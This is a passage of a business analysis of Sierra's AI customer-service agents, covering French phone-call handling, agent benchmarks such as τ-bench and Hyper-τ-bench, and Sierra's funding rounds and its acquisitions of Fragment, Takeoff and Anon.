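The exception for obvious cases probably won't help much on the phone. Sierra tries to make its voices sound human, and the better it succeeds, the less obvious it is that the caller is talking to software. Disclosing this in one sentence of the greeting solves the problem and takes about three seconds.

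### One phone call in French

Suppose Claire Lefebvre, a customer of the electricity supplier, calls from a station platform. She is moving out on 6 November and wants to end her contract on that date. After the greeting, the agent must complete five steps correctly.

The agent first has to turn the caller's speech into text. Lefebvre sounds like Lefèvre, and on a bad line "six" is easily confused with "dix" (ten). Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears* describes sending the audio to several transcription providers at once and combining their answers, taking into account what the caller has said so far. In Sierra's own tests, this reduced the share of utterances with a meaning-changing error by about 25% compared with the best single provider.

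Sierra also gives the transcription models the name in the customer's record, so that they can match its spelling. It reports that this improved the rate at which its financial services agents verified callers' details by over 25%. The method might also make it easier for the wrong person to get through, because a model given the name Lefebvre may transcribe it when the caller says something similar. Sierra gives no figure for that. When the sound is too poor, the agent asks the caller to spell the name.

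The second step is to find the right document, in this example the procedure for moving house rather than the one for changing tariff. Sierra built its own search models for this and says they raise resolution rates by 16 percentage points in the best case.

Third, the agent checks the request against the rules. If the supplier requires a meter reading and refuses any end date in the past, the agent asks for the reading and confirms that 6 November is not in the past. Fourth, it enters that date as the end date in the contract system.

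Finally, the agent confirms what it has done. If it misheard "six" as "dix" at the start, this is Ms Lefebvre's last chance to catch the mistake. A careful developer would also have the agent read back the day of the week, because on a noisy platform she may miss the difference between "six" and "dix" but would notice if it said Tuesday instead of Friday.

### How small errors add up

If each of these five steps works 98% of the time and failures are independent, all five work in about 90% of calls (0.98 to the power of 5). For a supplier that gets 100,000 such calls a year, at least one step would fail in about 9,600 of them. If transcription works only 90% of the time, the share of calls in which all five steps work drops to 83%. Raising transcription back to 98% would then help about as much as making the other four steps perfect.

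Failures in real calls are not independent. If every failure occurred in the same 2% of calls, say the noisiest, the other 98% would still succeed. The steps also affect each other. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes how one misheard letter can make the identity check fail, along with every step that depends on it. But a good confirmation can rescue a call in which an earlier step went wrong.

### Testing with simulated customers: 𝜏-bench

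In June 2024, Sierra's researchers published *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024), which tests agents on this kind of work through 115 tasks at an invented retailer and 50 at an invented airline. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. When the conversation ends, a program checks only whether the company's database matches the one correct result and whether the agent told her both amounts.

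A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k tries at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. To estimate the score for each task from trials, they divide the number of ways to pick k tries from the successful ones by the number of ways to pick k from all of them, then average over all tasks. For a task with nine successes in ten tries and k = 2, the estimate is 36/45, or 80%.

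The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was just under 25%, but would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard. GPT-4o must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others. This helps developers, because testing will catch a request that nearly always fails but may miss one that fails one time in fifty.

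Yao and colleagues also tested the agent without the company's rules. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell by only about four points, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on both the cabin and the customer's membership level, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A general model cannot guess a French company's rules either, which is why so much of the work goes into collecting them.

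Models have improved a lot since. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese version of the test and reports new results on the English one for eleven recent models. The best scores were 88.9% in retail and 87.3% for the airline, using tasks that others had revised since 2024.

They also found that about 10% of the retail and airline tasks were invalid, for instance because the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use. The scoring also wrongly left out tries in which the agent repeatedly gave an empty answer, so one small model scored 93.3% on the airline tasks although half its tries had ended that way. Counting those tries as failures cut its score to 28.7%. The best models' scores barely changed, and the figures above include the correction.

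Sierra has added harder tests. One uses a bank's 698 documents, and a typical task requires information from almost 19 of them. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026 and 37.4% by May. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking* has since put the best at 51.3%. Another test has agents do the original tasks by phone. In Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the top score for voice agents rose from 30% to 67% in eight months, compared with about 85% for text agents.

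| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, in text | 61.2% (June 2024) | 88.9% (October 2026) |
| Airline, in text | 35.2% (June 2024) | 87.3% (October 2026) |
| Bank with many documents, in text | 25.5% (March 2026) | 51.3% (after May 2026) |
| Phone calls in English | 30% (August 2025) | 67% (April 2026) |

These scores are for models in a fairly simple setup, without the extra rules and checks that Sierra's developers add for a client. They are not directly comparable with the 70 to 90% resolution rates that Taylor quotes, which also include many easy requests.

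### How well agents understand French

On 20 April 2026, three days before it announced the Fragment deal, Sierra released *μ-Bench*, which tests only transcription. It compares five providers on 4,270 utterances from 250 phone calls. Venu Satuluri, who came to Sierra with Receptive, worked on it.

In these calls, which Sierra describes as real customer service conversations, the callers followed scripts and talked to an AI banking agent, according to Sierra's *Dataset Card for μ-Bench*. They used their own phones in their own surroundings, so the background noise and hesitations are real, but the customers' problems were made up.

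The usual measure of transcription accuracy counts wrong words, so a missing "uh" weighs as much as a wrong digit in a phone number. Sierra instead measures the share of utterances with an error that changes the meaning. The calls average 17 utterances. If 2% of utterances contained such an error, and the errors were spread at random, about 29% of calls would have at least one.

Google's model was the most accurate overall but among the slowest. Deepgram's was typically nearly eight times faster, but it made more mistakes outside English. Accuracy for Mandarin could be five times worse than for English.

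μ-Bench has no score for French, as its five locales are American English, Mexican Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. Sierra says it tests 42 languages internally, presumably including French, but it hasn't published those results. Hugging Face's *Can Voice Agents Handle Bilingual Customers* covers a transcription test with French, but the speakers mix it with English and ask about things like payroll and password resets, so the test is quite different from a customer's call to an electricity supplier.

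The best indirect evidence comes from *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), Sierra's test of whole phone calls in six languages, though it also omits French. In 4,500 simulated calls, voice agents completed almost as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, with gaps of at most 3.2 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points in Mandarin and 14.7 points in Korean.

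Much of the loss in Korean and Mandarin occurred when agents looked up the caller's account. They often put the family name where the given name should go, or mishandled the change of script. French uses the same name order and alphabet as English, so its results should be closer to those for Spanish than for Korean. However, silent letters, such as the "b" in Lefebvre, could make French names harder to spell from speech.

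A French agent also has to avoid mixing "vous" and "tu", the formal and informal words for "you". Native speakers who reviewed the calls in Portuguese found agents making the equivalent mistake. Calls have to be short too. xAI's Grok, the voice model that completed the most tasks, averaged 24.7 minutes per call, about twice as long as the others, and few people would stay on the line that long to end an electricity contract.

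Translating a working English agent can also break it. Yano and colleagues compared their careful Japanese version of the retail tasks with a machine-translated one. With the same model, the test itself caused 4 of 342 attempts to fail in the careful version and 54 in the machine-translated one, mainly because the agent read its instructions in Japanese while the tools still expected English values. The French equivalent would be an agent that sends "résilié" to a contract system that only recognises "cancelled", an error that someone who reads both languages would spot quickly.

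### Does Ghostwriter make local developers unnecessary?

Sierra launched Ghostwriter, its agent for building agents, on 25 March 2026, four weeks before it announced the Fragment deal. It seems odd to buy a company for its developers just after releasing software that does much of their work.

Ghostwriter covers most of the stages above. A client uploads procedures, transcripts, recordings or photos of a whiteboard, and Ghostwriter works out what the agent should do and builds it. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, people no longer need to write connections to other systems, create simulations or sort through problems by hand. Ghostwriter also looks for improvements in real conversations, tests them and prepares them for review.

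Clients seem to like it. In Sierra's *How customer teams became agent builders*, published three months after the launch, an executive at the stationery company Minted says changes that used to take days or weeks of coordination now happen in real time. Sierra also invited 30 people from 17 companies to try the software. *Takeaways from our Ghostwriter Hackathon* reports that all of them left with a working agent, whatever their technical background, but doesn't mention whether any of those agents were used with customers.

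Sierra's own research suggests that AI cannot yet develop agents reliably on its own. *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, from 8 September 2026, gives an AI the records of an invented business and a simulated client who answers questions. The AI has to build a customer service agent, which is then tested on customers the AI has never seen. The best AI working alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, built an agent that passed 23.9% of the tasks. When a similar model worked with an engineer who knew the business well, their agent passed 82.2%.

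The AI developers mostly failed at finding out what the client wanted. In the banking case, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client knew 20 or more of the requirements. Agents whose AI developer had asked no questions passed 5% of the tasks that an engineer's agent almost always passed, and each of the first two questions raised that rate by about ten percentage points. The AI developers also made some poor technical choices. One sentence of advice on how to structure the agent raised a score from 31% to 67%.

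The test did not include Ghostwriter, which may do better because Sierra designed it for this job. There is little reason to suspect the numbers. Sierra benefits from a result that makes its engineers look valuable, but it benefits at least as much from selling Ghostwriter, which the test makes harder.

People also make the final decision. On its product page, *Ghostwriter*, Sierra promises that clients can see what the software has built and approve it before it goes live. Someone at the electricity supplier still has to decide whether the agent may end a contract without a meter reading, and someone has to persuade the IT department to give the agent access to the contract system.

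Sierra's hiring is consistent with this. The company calls agent strategists its fastest-growing team and says tools like Ghostwriter make the job possible by letting one person take an agent from idea to launch. Its Paris adverts for an engineer and a strategist appeared almost three months after Ghostwriter.

Ghostwriter therefore makes it less useful to buy a startup for people who write code, and more useful to buy one for people who can question a French company's staff, notice what the documents leave out and judge whether the result is good enough. Moindrot and Genthial are engineers who ran their own company, so they have probably done some of both kinds of work. It is uncertain how long that advantage will last. The best score on the airline tasks rose from 35% to 87% in a little over two years, and AI developers could learn to ask more questions at least as quickly.

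## What Sierra did next, and what it shows about the Fragment purchase

On 4 May 2026, eleven days after the Fragment announcement, Sierra wrote that it was raising $950 million at a valuation of over $15 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Tiger Global and GV. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, gave the valuation as $15.8 billion including the new money, so the investors were buying about 6% of the company.

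A round of that size usually takes weeks to arrange, so Sierra was probably negotiating it when it bought Fragment. It could certainly afford a very small startup, as it said it now had more than $1 billion to invest. Two years earlier, most of its clients' agents had tracked orders and reset passwords. Sierra was now going well beyond customer support, building agents to arrange mortgages, recommend products and persuade subscribers to stay.

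### Horizon and Takeoff

On 16 July, Sierra launched Horizon, a platform for agents that pursue one goal over days, weeks or months. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* gives the example of a US healthcare provider that uses Horizon to schedule referrals from family doctors to specialists. A single appointment can take dozens of texts and calls with the patient, the specialist and the referring doctor.

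An agent is of little use for this unless it can remember earlier conversations. Suppose the patient doesn't answer the first text. A Horizon agent remembers the case, waits, and decides whether to text again or phone. When the patient replies that she can only come on Fridays, the agent asks the specialist's office for a Friday appointment and learns that a blood test is missing. It contacts the family doctor about the test and gets back to the patient once it has a date to offer. According to Sierra's *Horizon*, clients decide which steps need a person's approval, and the software stops contacting people who have opted out.

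Sierra charges for the outcome here too and covers its own computing costs, so failure is more expensive for it than in ordinary customer support. In an invented example, a booked appointment earns Sierra $30, and each referral takes 30 texts and calls at $0.40 each, or $12, whether or not the patient books. Sierra would lose money if fewer than 40% of referrals ended in an appointment.

A week after the launch, on 23 July, Sierra announced that it was buying Takeoff, a 14-month-old startup that made agents of this kind. CXM's *Sierra Acquires Long-Horizon Agent Startup Takeoff* reports that the company was based in the San Francisco Bay Area and had raised $15 million. In his announcement on Sierra's blog, Takeoff's chief executive, Aakash Thumaty, wrote that the company had three people and had gone from no revenue in January to a yearly rate of almost $10 million, with several contracts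 worth over $1 million each.

Thumaty also wrote that the two teams were building Horizon together. But he had first sat down with Taylor and Bavor only "a few weeks" earlier, and the healthcare provider was already using Horizon the day it launched, so Sierra had probably built much of the platform before Takeoff arrived. Takeoff added a runtime that its customers in five industries were already using. This software keeps an agent running and remembers each case.

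### New offices and Anon

In August, Sierra announced an office in Munich to serve Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and eleven days later it announced one in Seoul. Sierra's June job adverts for Paris had already listed Munich among its "growing offices", so the announcement dates are only a rough guide to when Sierra starts work in a country.

Bavor named no Korean customer in *Sophisticated agents for the most demanding companies*, Sierra's post about Seoul, but he reported that the Spanish bank BBVA had launched the first long-running Horizon agent in 30 days, for customers in Spain and Argentina. BBVA is the second big Spanish bank Sierra has named as a client, after Santander.

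Sierra's fifth purchase, Anon, came on 5 November. In *Sierra acquires Anon*, Mason (2026) described his startup's software as a way for agents to use websites as people do, by signing in, moving through pages and filling out forms. This helps when the other organization has no API. For example, a clinic may need an insurer's permission for a scan, and the insurer may accept requests only through a website for doctors. The agent has to sign in, get past the security code, complete the form and come back later for the decision.

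Mason called reliability the hardest problem in this kind of work. Anon's agents sometimes ran for hours on a single task and had to recover when something broke. The startup had raised more than $13 million and had hundreds of customers, and some of the large companies it built agents for were also Sierra clients. Mason tied the deal directly to Horizon, whose agents have to work across several systems to finish a job.

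### Has the $1.75 billion round closed?

Sierra announced another funding round on 23 November. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Taylor and Bavor wrote that the company raised $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, and that Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. The valuation had almost doubled since May.

Annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million by the end of October, up from $150 million in February. It rose by more than $150 million in the third quarter alone, according to a post listed on Sierra's author page for Bret Taylor. Takeoff's contracts, worth less than $10 million a year, can explain very little of that increase. The new valuation is about 75 times annual recurring revenue. The May valuation was about 96 times the $165 million Taylor gave in March, but revenue had probably grown by May, so the ratio probably fell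 by less than the drop from 96 to 75.

There is no public confirmation that the round has closed, meaning that the investors have signed and paid. Sierra wrote "We're raising", and the text of Stanciuc's *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (2026) also uses "is raising". International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports Sierra as saying that it "raised" the money, which is a stronger claim than Sierra made.

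Sierra's use of "We're raising" in November is not a sign of trouble, since it used the same words in May. But in May it also said that it now had more than $1 billion to invest, and it made no similar statement in November. No closing had been announced by 5 December. If the round closes in full, Sierra will have raised about $3.3 billion since its launch.

### Traces of Fragment after April 2026

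Searches found nothing later than the announcement about the founders' current roles, a named French customer or a product feature derived from Fragment. Taylor's author page lists nine posts between 31 August and 23 November, and none has Fragment or France in its title or summary.

The lack of a named French customer is probably the most informative of these gaps, because Sierra names clients whenever it can. In the November announcement, Taylor and Bavor listed sixteen customers founded in the nineteenth century or earlier, including Pearson, Next and HSBC from Britain and Santander from Spain. None is French, although France has plenty of banks and insurers that old. GV's *Sierra* counts customers in 15 countries but doesn't list the countries, so France may be one of them.

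Seven months is also a short time to win a large company as a customer. Most of the launches Sierra advertises took between 30 days and ten weeks, but those figures presumably exclude the months it can take to persuade a bank to sign.

We can infer less from not knowing the founders' roles, because Sierra doesn't usually announce what its engineers are working on. Keita Morikawa's job at Sierra Japan is public partly because a Tokyo district invited him to speak at an event. Sierra could also have a feature based on Fragment's code without anyone outside the company knowing where it came from.

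Sierra advertised several jobs aimed at France, but it started before it bought Fragment. Taro's *Software Engineer, Agent (French speaking)*, a job listing from August 2025 or earlier, shows that Sierra was looking for French-speaking agent engineers in London, at $215,000 to $329,000 a year. Sierra's *Sales Engineer (France)*, an advert for someone to demonstrate the product to potential clients, was online by early April 2026. The two adverts for agent developers in Paris followed in June. They show that Sierra still needed people in Paris after Moindrot and Genthial joined, but it would probably have placed those adverts even if it hadn't bought Fragment.

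### The five purchases compared

| Startup | Announced | Place | What Sierra or the startup said Sierra was getting | Technology named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive AI | 26 March 2025 | Not stated | Two founders with experience of voice agents, and their voice technology | Yes, "already integrated" |
| Opera Tech | 27 March 2026 | Tokyo | Local relationships and experience with large Japanese companies | No |
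| Fragment | 23 April 2026 | Paris | Two founders to strengthen agent development in France | No, in the passages quoted |
| Takeoff | 23 July 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | A runtime for long-running agents, and a team to help build Horizon | Yes |
| Anon | 5 November 2026 | Not stated | A team's expertise and access to its technology for using websites | Yes |

Sierra put a country in the titles of two of its five acquisition announcements, "Sierra acquires Opera Tech in Japan" and "Sierra acquires Fragment in France", and seems to have named no technology in either post. The other three titles include only the acquired company's name, and those posts explain what its technology does.

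The two groups also differ in how much the startups had raised. Takeoff had raised $15 million and Anon more than $13 million, while Opera Tech had raised about $600,000. Digital Today cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that Fragment raised about $2 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Zero G Talent lists $500,000. Even $2 million is far less than Takeoff or Anon had raised, but it would have given Fragment about $65,000 a month until Sierra bought it, enough to pay a few employees as well as the founders.

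The comparison is imperfect because the announcements had different authors. Thumaty and Mason wrote those for Takeoff and Anon, and founders like to explain what they have built. Bavor evidently wrote the one for Fragment, and he had less reason to go into detail. The Receptive post is a fairer comparison because it is also short and in Sierra's own voice. In it, Sierra praised the founders and said in the next sentence what their technology was doing in its product.

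### Did Sierra want Fragment's software?

Fragment's software would fit Horizon well. Arranging a loan or getting permission for a scan involves checking documents and waiting for approvals, much like the operations work Fragment started with. When a Horizon agent needs a person's approval, the case has to go into somebody's queue, and Fragment had built software to manage such queues. Bavor also described what Fragment does for businesses, which suggests Sierra had some interest in the product.

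But Sierra is not known to have linked Fragment to Horizon or any other product. The announcements for Receptive, Takeoff and Anon made clear where their technology would go. Sierra has made no such statement about Fragment in more than seven months. During that time, it launched its biggest new platform since 2024 and presented Takeoff as the partner in building it.

Sierra could also have built something similar without buying a company. A very small team made Fragment's software for fintech companies' staff, who would log in and work through a list. Adapting it to Sierra's agents might well have taken longer than writing a new approval queue. Some of the code or ideas may have ended up in Sierra's product, but they are unlikely to have been the reason for the deal.

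### Did Sierra want a way into France?

The main evidence for this reading is Sierra's own words. Bavor opened with praise for European businesses, put France in the title and wrote that the founders would strengthen agent development there. Sierra had also just bought Opera Tech to help it in Japan, so a similar plan for France would not be surprising.

The order of events counts against the idea that Sierra bought Fragment to enter the French market. Sierra announced its Paris office 129 days before the Fragment deal, and it was looking for French-speaking engineers at least eight months before the deal. By April it was also advertising for somebody to help sell in France. Sierra was already in the French market, at least as a seller, so it did not need Fragment to get there.

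Fragment also had little to offer Sierra as a way to enter the French market. It has no publicly known French customers. Sierra stressed local relationships when it bought Opera Tech, but is not known to have done so for Moindrot and Genthial.

Sierra doesn't generally need to buy a startup to enter a country. It has announced offices in eight cities outside the United States and has bought a local company in only two of them. It hasn't bought a company in Spain, but its results there look better than in France, with both BBVA and Santander as clients.

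The objections don't rule out a weaker version of this reading, that Sierra may have bought Fragment to speed up work it had already begun in France. This is close to what Bavor wrote, and it would mean that Sierra bought the company mainly for its founders.

### Did Sierra want the two founders?

Moindrot and Genthial are the only part of Fragment that Sierra is known to have said it would use. Their experience also matches what Sierra later asked for when it advertised for an engineer in Paris.

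Sierra also had good reason to value such people. In the Takeoff announcement, Thumaty wrote that a great product without good deployment "loses to a mediocre product with an amazing deployment team". He had an interest in saying this because he was describing his own startup, but Sierra published it, and it fits the company's practice of giving every customer a dedicated team.

The main objection is that buying a company is an expensive way to hire two people. Fenwick, Sierra's law firm, lists seventeen lawyers for the purchase of Takeoff, which had a team of three. If PitchBook's estimate is right and Fragment's investors had the usual right to be repaid first, Sierra would have had to pay more than about $2 million for the founders to gain anything from the sale. That is about $1 million per founder, or roughly three to five years' pay at the rates in the London advert. Two hires would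 also add less than 1% to Sierra's staff, which already numbered about 300 in November 2025.

However, Sierra might not have been able to hire the founders otherwise. Founders who have taken investors' money can't easily close their company to take a job, whereas a sale gives the investors something back. The purchase also brought in both founders, who have worked together since MetaMap. Sierra was about to raise $950 million, so a few million dollars would have been a small price for starting its Paris team with two experienced engineers.

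Sierra never said what jobs Fragment's founders, Moindrot and Genthial, would do, which is harder to explain. When Sierra bought Opera Tech, that company's founders joined to lead Sierra in Japan. If Moindrot and Genthial had come to run the French business, Sierra would probably have said so, since French companies would want to know whom to call. More likely they joined as senior engineers, perhaps with a small team to build. On the available evidence, the deal was an acqui-hire for the Paris team. A French customer who credits the founders would support that view, and a product that Sierra traces to Fragment would count against it.

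Datadog, a US company whose software monitors its clients' computer systems, also bought a French-Canadian startup, Adaptive ML, mainly for its people in 2026, but for a very different purpose. FW.MEDIA's *DATADOG rachète ADAPTIVE ML pour renforcer son laboratoire d'IA* (2026) reported on 1 July that Adaptive ML would join Datadog's AI research laboratory, which develops models for monitoring and cybersecurity. Adaptive ML specialised in improving existing models through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It had raised $20 million in 2024, partly from Datadog co-founder Olivier Pomel. The purchase price is not public, but FW.MEDIA considers $100 million to $200 million plausible. Datadog wanted rare research skills that it can use in any country. Sierra can also use Moindrot and Genthial's engineering skills anywhere, but their French is much more useful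 to it in Paris.
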